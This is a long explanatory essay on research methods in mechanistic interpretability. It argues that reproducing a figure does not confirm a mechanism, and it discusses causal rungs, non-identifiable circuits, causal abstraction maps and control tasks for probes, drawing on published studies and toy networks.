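# Reproducing an Interpretability Figure and Confirming the Mechanism Behind It

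## What a reproduced figure shows and what a mechanistic claim adds

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers inspect and alter the internal parts of neural networks to try to explain how the networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training determines the network's internal computations, so developers usually cannot describe the steps that lead from input to output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, because researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them.

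Such a hypothesis is a mechanistic claim, a statement about which internal parts of a network carry out a computation and how. The word "mechanistic" has come to be used more loosely over the years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current uses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research. In the strictest use, a mechanistic claim is a causal claim that particular parts, working in a particular way, turn a given input into a given output.

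Papers support claims of this kind with figures, and a second team can often obtain the same figure. That alone does not confirm the claim, because two different mechanisms can yield the same figure. Similarly, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internals.

### The methods and their figures

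A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those it receives. **Activations** are the numbers at a given location inside the network as it processes an input. The simplest figure is a passage of text with each word coloured by one neuron's activation. Researchers who inspected neurons by hand in the 2010s found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

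**Attention heads** are components of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each word, a head assigns weights to the words so far and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The usual figure is a grid of these weights. Induction heads, a well-known type, help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe some heads as searching for an earlier "A" and others as attending to whatever came after it.

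A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, from activations alone. The figure plots the probe's accuracy, often layer by layer.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a network with its value from another run. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), the researcher records one component's activation while the network processes "The managers". The researcher then runs the network on "The manager", replacing that component's activation with the recorded value, and measures how far the network's preference moves from "is" towards "are". Repeating this for every component and word position gives a heatmap.

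The copying can also go the other way, from an intact ("clean") run into an altered ("corrupted") one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the usual score for that direction as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the network's scores for the right and the wrong word. A recovery of 0 means that the patch restored none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it restored all of it.

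**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. The choice of replacement value matters. Mueller considers zero generally unprincipled unless it is the unit's normal resting value. The figure plots performance as the researcher removes more and more components.

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Papers present it as a diagram with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full network's behaviour under a stated test.

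Neurons and attention heads rarely serve a single function, which makes both hard to use as units of explanation. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller model that addresses this problem by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The figure typically shows several features, each with a short label and the texts that activate it most strongly, plus a measure of how well the sum reconstructs the original vector.

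### Rerunning, reproducing, replicating, confirming

Suppose a paper reports that patching one attention head restores 80% of some behaviour, and concludes that the head computes that behaviour. A second team can do four separate things with this result.

The team can rerun the code, meaning that the program finishes without error. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability studies by AI research agents, found that execution failures were common. It also found that some results did not come out the same, which it treats as the more serious problem. The team can also reproduce the figure, obtaining 80% again with the original model, data and method. It can replicate the effect, finding a similar head with new prompts, a new model or a new implementation. Finally, it can confirm the mechanism, which requires a test whose result would have been different if the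 paper's conclusion about what the head does were wrong.

Other fields use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed the definitions, found little agreement, and proposed grading a reproduction by how much of the original it matches. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw outputs match, analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if only the conclusion is the same. For the patching paper, these would mean, roughly, the same output on every prompt, a similar heatmap from different outputs, and a different-looking heatmap that the second team reads the same way. The last grade is lenient, since two teams may agree on a conclusion because they share an assumption about what heatmaps mean.

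Gundersen distinguishes between trusting a result and believing a hypothesis. Repeating an experiment makes people more confident in its result, but support for the hypothesis grows only when somebody runs a new and different experiment that could have contradicted it. In the extreme case, where another investigator runs the same program on the same hardware, Gundersen says the repetition amounts to somebody else pushing the button and has little if any value.

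Interpretability comes closer to that limiting case than most sciences do. A psychologist who repeats a study gets new people, but a researcher who repeats a patching experiment gets the same weights, and as Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed intervention completely determine the network's output. A reproduction is still useful for checking that the code implements the paper's method, that the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of prompts, and that the paper reports what was found. These checks provide little evidence about whether the head computes the behaviour.

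Some evaluations now account for part of this distinction in their scoring. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments, and compares it with two other systems on reproducing 16 recent papers. The scoring covers data handling, statistics, and whether the method suits the claim. For causal claims, it also covers whether the system actually intervened or relied on correlations, so a system could match every number in a paper and still lose marks for its method.

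### False conclusions that reproduce

A false claim can survive many honest repetitions. *Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which researchers want to know what proportion of ravens are black, and their method is to answer "one half" whatever the sample contains. Every laboratory that uses this method gets the same answer, which is wrong unless half of all ravens are black. A more realistic case is a bug in shared code, where two laboratories get the same wrong result because they ran the same faulty script.

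Even without a bug, a result can reproduce and still not identify the true model. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) describes a community that has three candidate models of a phenomenon but always tests the same two against each other, neither of them true. The one closer to the truth wins most of the time, so the result reproduces, but the community never finds the true model because nobody tests it.

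They then simulated less contrived communities choosing among 14 statistical models, one of which generated the data. At each step a scientist proposed a model and compared it with the current consensus on fresh data, and the winner became the new consensus. The communities differed in how their members chose what to propose. In one community, nearly everyone was a "boundary tester" who only added interaction terms to the consensus model. This community reached almost perfect reproducibility but rarely had the true model as its consensus, because it tended to compare two false models that differed enough for the same one to keep winning. A community of "mavericks", who proposed models at random, found the true model quickly but reproduced its results less often. Across all the simulations, the correlation between the rate of reproducibility and the time spent with the true model as consensus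 was −0.02.

Devezer and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus in their simulation has no memory, so a single lost comparison overturns it, which they call unsatisfactory. They also stress that true results reproduce when the true model is among the candidates, the signal is detectable and the method is sound. They show that false results can be highly reproducible, but they don't estimate how often this happens in any real field.

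Still, the pattern is easy to recognise in interpretability. A team that compares its favoured circuit with randomly chosen components will find that the circuit outperforms them, and so will everyone who repeats the comparison. Repeating it cannot reveal the actual mechanism if that mechanism was never among the candidates.

### Pearl's ladder and the quantity behind a figure

The claims a figure can support depend on the kind of question it answers. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, often called the rungs of a ladder, and illustrates them with everyday examples.

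*Association* concerns which things occur together. Sales records are enough to show, for example, that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody changes something, for example by doubling the price. Old sales records alone cannot settle that, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. No amount of information from a lower rung can answer a question on a higher one.

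Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, with refusal as their running example (a chatbot declining a harmful request).

- On the association rung, a researcher finds that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This licenses the statement that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not license the statement that the layer computes refusal.
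- On the intervention rung, the researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes. The edit therefore affects refusal under the conditions tested. Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the edit would work on a new kind of attack, stays open.
- On the counterfactual rung, the researcher takes one prompt on which the model wrongly complied and looks for the change in activations that would have made it refuse. An answer holds for that run, and carrying it over to other prompts takes further assumptions.

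Probe accuracies, SAE reconstruction scores and feature labels are evidence of association, while patching, ablation and circuit scores are evidence from interventions.

Besides the rungs, Pearl distinguishes the question someone wants answered, the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer it, and the *estimate*, which is the number computed from the data. Joshi and colleagues use these terms to compare the estimand a paper's narrative requires with the one its method identifies. Their pilot annotation of published papers suggests that the two often differ. They clearly differ for the refusal probe, whose accuracy estimates how well one can read refusal off a layer, while the claim is about what would happen if that layer changed. The probe would score just as well if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that drove both the activations and the refusals.

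The mismatch is subtler with patching. Asiaee expresses a patching score as an average over stated populations of inputs and interventions, and shows that changing either population changes the claim. In one of his setups, the experimenter swaps each internal coordinate with some probability. Disturbances are mild at a probability of 0.1 and severe at 0.5, so a high score at 0.1 is no evidence about the score at 0.5.

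Sampling error is a separate and much easier problem. By Asiaee's simplest bound, 738 runs are enough to estimate such an average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Another ten thousand runs would narrow the interval around that average, but they would not help if the claim is about a different quantity.

Even evidence from the right rung may be consistent with several answers. An answer is identified when it is the only one consistent with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". One neuron causes it to choose the masculine "el". In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor, so the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased only in the first case, but intervening on the neuron changes the output in both.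 Only sentences about female doctors or male people who are not doctors can decide between the two readings.

Researchers disagree about how far out of reach the top rung, counterfactuals, is. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Pearl treats counterfactuals as special because nobody can take a treated patient and run the same experiment again without the drug, but researchers can rerun a network without the intervention. Mueller, a co-author of the Joshi paper, wrote two years earlier that counterfactuals in neural networks are easy to obtain because researchers have complete control over the computation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise treats the network's computation graph as the causal graph, so an intervention sets one variable to a new value and everything downstream changes accordingly.

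For claims about components, Mueller's argument seems stronger. A single extra run can settle whether this output would have changed if this head's activation had been zero. The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept, because nobody knows which edit corresponds to "the same prompt, but the model did not regard it as harmful", and no number of reruns can identify it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

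"This head computes the behaviour" combines several claims. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it, while the rest of the network runs as usual, destroys the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers remove the other candidate components. It is *unique* if no other component, or set of components, within some stated class would also produce the behaviour.

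Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patch shows only that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but papers often call the component "the" mechanism, which also implies that it is necessary and unique. A partial remedy, which they take from Heimersheim and Nanda, is to patch in both directions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run gives evidence about sufficiency, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run gives evidence about necessity. Uniqueness has to be tested separately, because other circuits can implement the same input-output behaviour.

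Testing for necessity also misses causes in cases of what philosophers of causation call overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so neither counts as a cause in a test that removes one rock at a time. Mueller argues that such coincidences are rare in daily life but common in neural networks, where engineers can often prune a good part of the model with little loss of performance. Ablating components one at a time will therefore systematically miss causes.

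### Two networks that share their figures

In a small example, two networks, A and B, receive a bit x that is 0 or 1 equally often, and their task is to output x. Both copy x to two internal units, h1 and h2. Network A outputs h1 and ignores h2. Network B outputs "h1 or h2", which is 1 if either unit is 1.

Suppose a paper studies one of these networks and claims that h2 holds the input bit but is not used to compute the output. The claim is true of A and false of B.

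| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no intervention | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a probe on h2 | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with h2 set to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with h1 set to 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy with both set to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with h2 set to 1 | 100% | 50% |

The paper's evidence might well be the probe on h2 and the ablation of h2, which give the same results in networks A and B. Together they look like a decent case, because the information is there and removing it does no harm. But a second team working on network B could reproduce both results to the last decimal, then get them again with its own code and a freshly trained copy, and the claim would still be false. The ablation belongs to the second rung because it is an intervention, but it doesn't distinguish A from B either.

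Zeroing h1 distinguishes the two networks, while the probe and the other single-unit ablation do not. With h1 zeroed, Network A always outputs 0 and is right half the time, while Network B still gets the correct answer from h2 every time.

A and B give different outputs only in the state (0, 1), with h1 off and h2 on. In ordinary running h1 and h2 always agree, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Zeroing h2 adds only (1, 0). Zeroing h1 produces (0, 1) whenever x is 1, and setting h2 to 1 produces it whenever x is 0, which is why the last row of the table also separates the networks. Setting h2 to 1 follows Mueller's advice to inject activity into silent components as well as ablating active ones.

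Patching shows the same dependence on direction. Copying h2 from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 leaves A's output at 0 but switches B's to 1. Copying h2 from the x = 0 run into the x = 1 run changes neither network's output. A heatmap made only from patches in the second direction would show a blank square for h2 in both networks.

The two networks also differ on all three properties defined above. In A, h1 is necessary, sufficient and, among single units, unique. In B, neither unit is necessary, and each is sufficient when the other is zero, so neither is unique. Zeroing both units reduces each network to 50%, which shows that the pair matters but not what each unit contributes.

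Two binary units have only four states, so anyone can check them all. A language model has far too many states to check, and the researcher doesn't start with a list of rival mechanisms. The questions that separate A from B still apply to a published figure: which other mechanisms would have produced it, and has anyone run a test on which they would give different results?

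## Proofs and exhaustive searches: one behaviour, many valid explanations

Networks A and B were easy to tell apart because somebody had designed them to differ. It is harder to say how many explanations fit a network that came out of ordinary training. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search exhaustively and counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests, and they rarely found exactly one.

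### Enumerating the explanations of an XOR network

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR suits the purpose because it can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. A full explanation must specify which gates the network combines and which neurons implement each one. Two explanations conflict if they involve different gates or assign the same gates to different neurons.

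In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed, and calculated

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs)

For each perfect circuit, meaning one with an error of 0, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, layer by layer. A label is consistent if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate should give 1 from those where it should give 0.

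In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching carried out on the algorithm and the network in parallel. Suppose the algorithm computes P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("the inputs are not both 1"), and outputs 1 if P and Q are both 1. On the input (1, 1), Q is 0 and so is the output. On (0, 1), Q is 1. Copying that value of Q into the (1, 1) run changes the algorithm's output to 1. If some neuron really holds Q, then copying its activation from the network's (0, 1) run into the (1, 1) run should change the network's output to 1 as well. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how often the two agree:

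IIA = (input pairs on which the two altered outputs match) / (all input pairs)

With four possible inputs there are 16 ordered pairs. A mapping from variables to neurons is perfect if IIA is 1 for every variable.

The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, the team tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. Both had perfect mappings, for a total of 159, not counting any mapping covered by a more inclusive one.

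A circuit from another XOR network, for which the paper prints all 24 sets of labels, shows why one neuron can carry so many labels. In one reading, two first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither", and a second-layer neuron receives both values. "Neither" can't be 1 while "not both" is 0, so the second-layer neuron receives only three of the four combinations. The labels "OR" and "copy of the first value" differ only on the missing combination, so both count as consistent. Moving the cut-off from 0.777 to 0.987 adds a further label, "first but not second". This is an unplanned case of the problem that the state (0, 1) caused in Networks A and B.

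Some of these explanations differ only in notation. In that network, the formulas "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" both have perfect mappings, but few people would call them rival mechanisms, because they occupy the same neurons and swapping the 0s and 1s of the intermediate values turns one into the other. Other differences matter in practice. "At least one" fits equally well at either of two first-layer neurons, so anyone who wanted to edit that step would have to choose between them.

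### Network size, number of tasks and real images

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many trained networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because they skipped the densest circuits to keep the search feasible. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

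Training on more tasks had the opposite effect, reducing the number of valid explanations. The number fell significantly as networks learned up to four gates at once, with no clear change from four to six. The team had expected a fall, reasoning that a network trained on more tasks uses its activations more efficiently and may rely on a smaller part of its structure for each one. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but they are also vastly larger, and these experiments can't establish whether size or the number of tasks has the stronger effect.

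The one test on real data used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The team trained a network with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons to tell 0s from 1s. The whole network has too many circuits to enumerate, so they searched only its last four layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the front part can continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so the test is better evidence about realistic data than about larger networks.

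### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

IIA belongs to a broader theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and intervening on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. In the XOR searches, the map could only assign variables to groups of neurons. Larger models often spread a concept across many neurons, so researchers usually let the map use new coordinates. They convert the activations to these coordinates, swap some of the coordinates between two runs, and convert back.

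Most work restricts the conversion to linear maps, which here amount to rotating the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, given five assumptions:

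- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to host the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

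In outline, the proof starts from the assumption that no layer loses information, so the activations at any layer determine the input. The map can therefore recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in one of the new coordinates, while the spare coordinates record everything else. An interchange intervention swaps the stored value and often creates a combination that no input produces. By the third assumption, some activations give the output that the algorithm predicts, and the map can convert the combination into those activations. IIA is then 1, even though the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

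A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried training some. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same type, either both made up of equal vectors or both of unequal ones. With linear maps, IIA dropped in the third layer for two of the three algorithms tested. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps, but a researcher who used only linear maps could easily have reported it as a finding about where the network holds the intermediate comparisons. The most complex maps still scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

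Sutter and colleagues also used *indirect object identification* (IOI), a common test task. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable that records the order in which the two names recur. They aligned this algorithm with Pythia models, a family of small language models, of 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. On the largest model, the most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to do the task around step 3,000. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, so these results go beyond what it proves.

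A randomly initialised model is a *computational null*, a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism. Other teams have tested probes and sparse autoencoders against such nulls, and the results were similarly awkward for those methods. Here the null shows that, with a flexible enough map, a second team could exactly reproduce an IIA of 100% on a model that has learned nothing.

Two results limit how far this problem extends in practice. One of the algorithms for the vector task, which copies the first vector into its variable, stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, so a suitable map exists for any algorithm, but people can't currently train all such maps. And when they used different names for training and testing in the IOI task, IIA on the test names was low. This second result suggests checking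 whether the variable for name order can be swapped between sentences with names that weren't used to train the map, which should work if someone has really located that variable.

### Four failure modes and two sources of ambiguity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these results in a wider scheme. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses to emotional situations using the standard statistics of the time. The paper separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong:

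- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it. The salmon is an example.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- *Mismatch between estimand and claim*: the researchers measured one quantity and made a claim about another, as with the refusal probe.

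Repeating a study with new seeds and new data is a good way to catch estimation error, but it is much less useful for catching the other three.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and traces it to two sources. The first is *underspecification*, where the permitted class of explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the observations. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to restrict the class. The second is *overdetermination*, the problem of the two rocks and the bottle, which lies in the network itself. It mainly affects causal methods, such as ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. The division isn't exact. Interchange interventions are a causal method, but the problem Sutter and colleagues found with them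 looks more like underspecification, since it arises because the map is so unconstrained.

The paper's worked example of overdetermination is essentially Network B, with the output "h1 or h2". The four candidate circuits contain neither unit, h1 alone, h2 alone, or both. The usual test sets every unit outside the circuit to 0 and checks the output. Every candidate except the empty circuit passes perfectly.

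Adding tests that set a single unit to 1 rules out every circuit except the one with both units. With h1 set to 1, Network B outputs 1 whatever the input, but the circuit that contains only h2 still outputs x, which is wrong whenever x is 0. The circuit with only h1 fails in the same way when h2 is set to 1. More generally, if at least one explanation passes every test exactly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. The example is simple because the reader already knows which intervention to add. Finding that intervention in a large network is, as the paper acknowledges, the open problem.

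### Evidence from pretrained language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that the small networks in their XOR study differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Three papers from 2026 looked for the problem in pretrained language models, and all three found at least some of it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the IOI task while everything else is set to zero. Their method learns which connections to keep and, after each success, penalises reusing connections from circuits it has already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, solved the task with 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is close to what chance would give. As the team collected 20 such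 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of just three connections, and forbidding any one of the three still left other good circuits.

This is strong evidence that circuits with little overlap exist in a real language model, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses each of them in normal operation. The method optimises which of some 32,000 connections to keep so that they solve the task, and it requires only that the model prefer the right name to the wrong one. It is also puzzling that accuracy fell to 46% when the team removed the first circuit and kept everything else, since more than nine-tenths of the second circuit was still in place. Perhaps the few shared connections matter a great deal, or perhaps the second circuit only works when the rest of the network is removed. Either way, showing that each circuit suffices in isolation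 does not establish that the model has two independent mechanisms.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided learned searches by choosing groups of neurons small enough to enumerate. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three model families, while random neurons never had that effect. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

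In the other 11 cases, every pair of subsets that flipped the answer shared at least one neuron. Subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer had only a small lead over the alternative, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was large. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cutoff between small and large leads came from inspecting part of the data. If this pattern holds up, uniqueness is a matter of degree that researchers can measure case by case. However, finding no alternatives among 12 chosen neurons doesn't rule out others elsewhere in the model.

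The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a less pessimistic reading. In Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the study found circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, and it describes discovery algorithms as drawing samples from a class of equivalent circuits. On this reading, a circuit diagram is too detailed, and the mechanism is whatever the equivalent circuits have in common. That would preserve some claims about *what* a model computes, but not a claim that the computation takes place in one particular set of components, as a circuit diagram appears to show.

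### Whether simplicity or linearity restores uniqueness

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. In Network B, the smallest circuits that pass the usual test are h1 alone and h2 alone. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats them alike must rank the two circuits equally. Simplicity is an even worse guide when the test includes the extra interventions, because the only circuit that still passes is the largest one.

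Restricting the maps to linear ones makes IIA informative again, but it does not establish that the model's representations are linear. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA under linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task as training went on, whereas the most complex non-linear maps scored near 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task as well. The paper also cites work which found that language models represent numbers along a helix, which is evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly.

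Even if every concept were linear, several explanations could remain. The 159 mappings in the XOR network assigned variables to whole neurons without changing coordinates, which is a tighter restriction than linearity. Requiring a linear map can prevent an algorithm from aligning with a model that has learned nothing, but it gives no way to choose between two algorithms that both align with the trained model.

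### The pragmatic reply

It may not matter that one behaviour has many valid explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions, and nobody needs to know which is the real one. Méloux and colleagues draw this comparison and allow that an explanation might only need to support prediction, control or decisions. A defender of one disputed method for patching subspaces of activations has similarly argued that its explanations are useful even if they misdescribe the mechanism. Nanda and others go further in a 2025 proposal, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, to judge interpretability by results on proxy tasks chosen so that success would mean progress towards a larger goal.

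Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. This amounts to requiring identification. They cite methods that worked until conditions changed: edits to a model's knowledge that reverted when someone paraphrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. They grant that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical uses, where people need to know when it will stop working. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatic view that the right explanation depends on its purpose, but holds that once the purpose is fixed, researchers must still report how many explanations serve it equally well.

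The physics comparison holds only where rival explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, as the two formulations of mechanics do. Many rival explanations of a network predict different results. If an engineer reads that h1 carries the behaviour and deletes h1, Network A will break but Network B will keep working, and no test on ordinary outputs could have predicted this difference.

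The pragmatic reply is therefore sound for a claim that goes no further than the tests behind it. One such claim is that patching these neurons changes the answer on prompts like these. This can be true even if the mechanism isn't unique, and a second team that gets the same figure on new prompts of that kind has confirmed most of it. The same result doesn't establish that these neurons are how the model finds the answer, because that would mean ruling out other explanations that also fit the figure.

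## Random networks and random labels: testing probe accuracy and feature scores

When a probe reaches 97% accuracy, researchers usually want to conclude more than that the property is decodable, for instance that the network computed the property or relies on it. At least four other explanations are consistent with that accuracy. The probe may have learned the task from its own training data. The labels may follow a surface cue, such as position in the text. The property may already be present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network. Or the network may represent the property without using it. Researchers have a control for each of these explanations, and a probe that passes one control can still fail another.

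### Random labels for the probe

If the property is part of speech, a probe could score well just by memorising each word's tag, because most words nearly always take the same one. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of memorising that "walk" goes with "verb".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a test. In their *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same set of 45, and every occurrence of the word carries that tag. "Walk" might be a preposition throughout. A language model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. *Selectivity* is the gap between the two scores:

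selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with linear probes and with small neural networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

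The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A plot of only the real-tag accuracy would hide this, because all three probes would look the same. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

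Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to extract from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, when in English it can be either. The ideal solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking, or at least a puzzling one. Its probe, which gets its answers by prompting the language model itself, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although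 the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The problem may be that selectivity attributes success on random labels to the probe alone.

As an alternative to accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. If a probe has to store a separate tag for every word, those tags add to the total.

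Random labels can also test for a surface cue, provided that the randomisation leaves the cue intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else about the activations does.

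All 50 of the main probes beat this control. The average margin in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.284 with a Llama model and 0.263 with a Qwen model. This is good evidence that position isn't the whole explanation, but a probe that relied on a different cue that varies within a position would also beat the control.

### Random networks for the property

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026 and read high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. It may well, but selectivity doesn't show where the encoding came from. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word embeddings, which depend only on a word's spelling, through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. A probe on the second layer of the trained ELMo was only 0.3 points more accurate. The embeddings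 already contained most of what a tagging probe needs before any layer processed the context.

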